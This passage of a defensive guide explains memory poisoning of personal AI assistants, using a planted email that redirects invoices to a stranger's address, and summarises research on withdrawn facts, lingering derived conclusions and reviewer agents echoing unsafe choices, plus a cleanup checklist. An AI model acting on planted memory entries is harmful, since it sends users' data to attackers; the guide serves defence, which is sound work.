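The first job is to sort the existing notes. Looking at all 5,000 for five seconds each would take about seven hours. It is faster to search the files for web addresses, email addresses and the headers that mail programs add, and move every match into the imported folder. If a fifth of the notes came from outside, about 1,000 belong there. The search will also move some of the owner's own notes, including the one with the accountant's real address, so the owner should move the important contacts back by hand. Notes of uncertain origin stay in the imported folder.

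The clipped message about the accountant now has an origin line marking it as an email from an unknown sender. When the owner types "Send the March invoices to my accountant," the sending assistant can't open that message, so it finds the older note and prepares an email to the real address.

If the accountant really had moved, invoices would go to the old mailbox until the owner phoned the accountant and wrote the new address in their own notes, which takes a few minutes once every few years. Newer contacts may have no older note, so the assistant would have to ask the owner for the address. The owner might then search the notes, find the stranger's message and copy the address from it. Only the origin line and the owner's caution could prevent that.

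An owner who won't spend half an hour a week could start with two measures, the imported folder and the ban on sending from sessions that open it. Together they would stop the attack as described and take about 12 of the 29 minutes.

### Why marking a note as wrong may not be enough

Suppose the owner had none of this in place, and the accountant calls to ask where the invoices are. An obvious fix is to tell the assistant that the new address was false. Whether this works depends on how the memory software handles withdrawn facts.

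Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems in September. Some such systems keep outdated facts as a history and mark them as invalid. The researchers loaded each system with a withdrawn policy, such as one that let a single reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement. They then asked an ordinary question, passed the search results to an agent and recorded whether it chose a safe or an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination. There was no attacker, since both policies belonged to the organisation.

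In the main test, two configurations returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. One was Graphiti with its normal settings, and the other was Mem0 after the researchers turned off a filter that normally hides expired entries. The agent received the text without the mark, so nothing showed which policy was current.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, out of 1,620 trials per row |
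|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| A search that leaves out withdrawn entries | 0% |

The check on the chosen action had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers told it which facts were outdated.

The overall rate is a product of two factors:

P(unsafe action) = P(withdrawn entry returned) × P(unsafe action | withdrawn entry returned)

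The second factor depends on the model and ranged from 15% to 60%. An owner has little control over it but can reduce the first factor to zero by removing the entry.

In another test, closer to how an owner would make a correction, the researchers gave the systems plain text that contradicted the old policy and left the software to recognise the change. Mem0, langmem and cognee stored both versions and didn't mark the old policy as withdrawn in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six, but Zep didn't pass the mark on to the program doing the search. An owner who types "that address was wrong" therefore can't assume that the software has marked the false address as withdrawn.

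Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the memory and the agent. It first removes entries that the memory system has marked. It then looks for two entries *x* and *y* on the same subject, using the sets of their content words, *W*(*x*) and *W*(*y*):

overlap(*x*, *y*) = |*W*(*x*) ∩ *W*(*y*)| / min(|*W*(*x*)|, |*W*(*y*)|)

If the overlap is at least 0.45 and the entries show a sign of disagreement, such as opposite words, different numbers or an extra "not", the guard withholds the older entry. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

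The guard suits outdated facts but not planted ones. Two notes that give different email addresses for the accountant may contain no opposite words, no numbers and no "not", so the guard would probably let both through. If it did detect the conflict, it would withhold the older note, which has the real address.

### Conclusions that survive a deletion

Deleting a planted entry may not remove what the assistant concluded from it. Shen and colleagues took Graphiti runs in which an agent had made the unsafe choice, and saved the agent's decision to memory as a new entry. Later agents then worked on related tasks with the withdrawn policy filtered out of their search results. When the researchers wrote the decision directly into memory, 72% of the next agents made the unsafe choice, and 83% did two steps later. With the same filter, there had been no unsafe actions before the decision was saved.

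The result was much milder when Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way. It stored only 43 of 358 decisions and automatically marked 21 of those as outdated. The later rates were 8% to 13%. The danger is greatest in systems that deliberately log what the assistant decided.

A second agent that reads the same store isn't an independent check either. In another test, a reviewing agent answered a separately worded question about which action the policy required. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96% of cases, and in 82% when the first agent had saved nothing. Part of this agreement may reflect how the same model reacts to the same two policies. Still, the owner shouldn't ask the assistant whether the accountant's address is correct while the false note is in the store.

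### Cleaning up after a planted note

1. **Stop the sending.** The owner disconnects the assistant from mail and copies the notes and its memories to a place it can't open. The copy is useful as evidence.
2. **Check the sent mail.** The owner searches it for the stranger's address, and then for every other address that first appeared after the clipping. This comes early because someone may have to warn the accountant, the clients named in the invoices and perhaps the bank.
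3. **Find the planted text.** With plain files, a search for the exact address takes seconds. It should also cover contacts, calendar, drafts and the assistant's memories. In an example from *MemoryDojo*, the assistant Letta had saved one planted instruction in two places, and a copy was still first in its list of memories 19 sessions later.
4. **Find what the assistant derived from it.** A summary may say only that the accountant has moved to a new address, without giving it, so an exact search will miss it. The version history lists every file that has changed since the clipping, and the owner can read those that the assistant wrote.
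5. **Restore the affected files.** Returning the whole store to an earlier date would also discard weeks of good notes. The owner can restore just the damaged files and delete the planted note. Entries in the assistant's own memory need separate deletion.
6. **Rebuild the search index.** Search tools often keep their own copy of the text. Vault Intelligence admits that a fault in its plugin once left large obsolete index files on users' disks without anyone noticing.
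7. **Repeat the request.** With sending still off, the owner asks for the invoices to go to the accountant and checks which address the assistant proposes.

The last step should also include a few related questions. *MemoryDojo* describes a search in the memory system Memora that returned 12 facts, none of them planted. The software then added seven past episodes linked to those facts, one of which contained the planted text. Similarly, a question about last year's tax return might retrieve the stranger's message through a link even if a request about the accountant does not.

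Without version history, steps 4 and 5 are much harder. The owner could sort the files by the date they last changed, but a later legitimate edit also changes that date, and the previous text is gone unless a backup has it. Setting up version history takes about an hour, and it has to happen before the attack.
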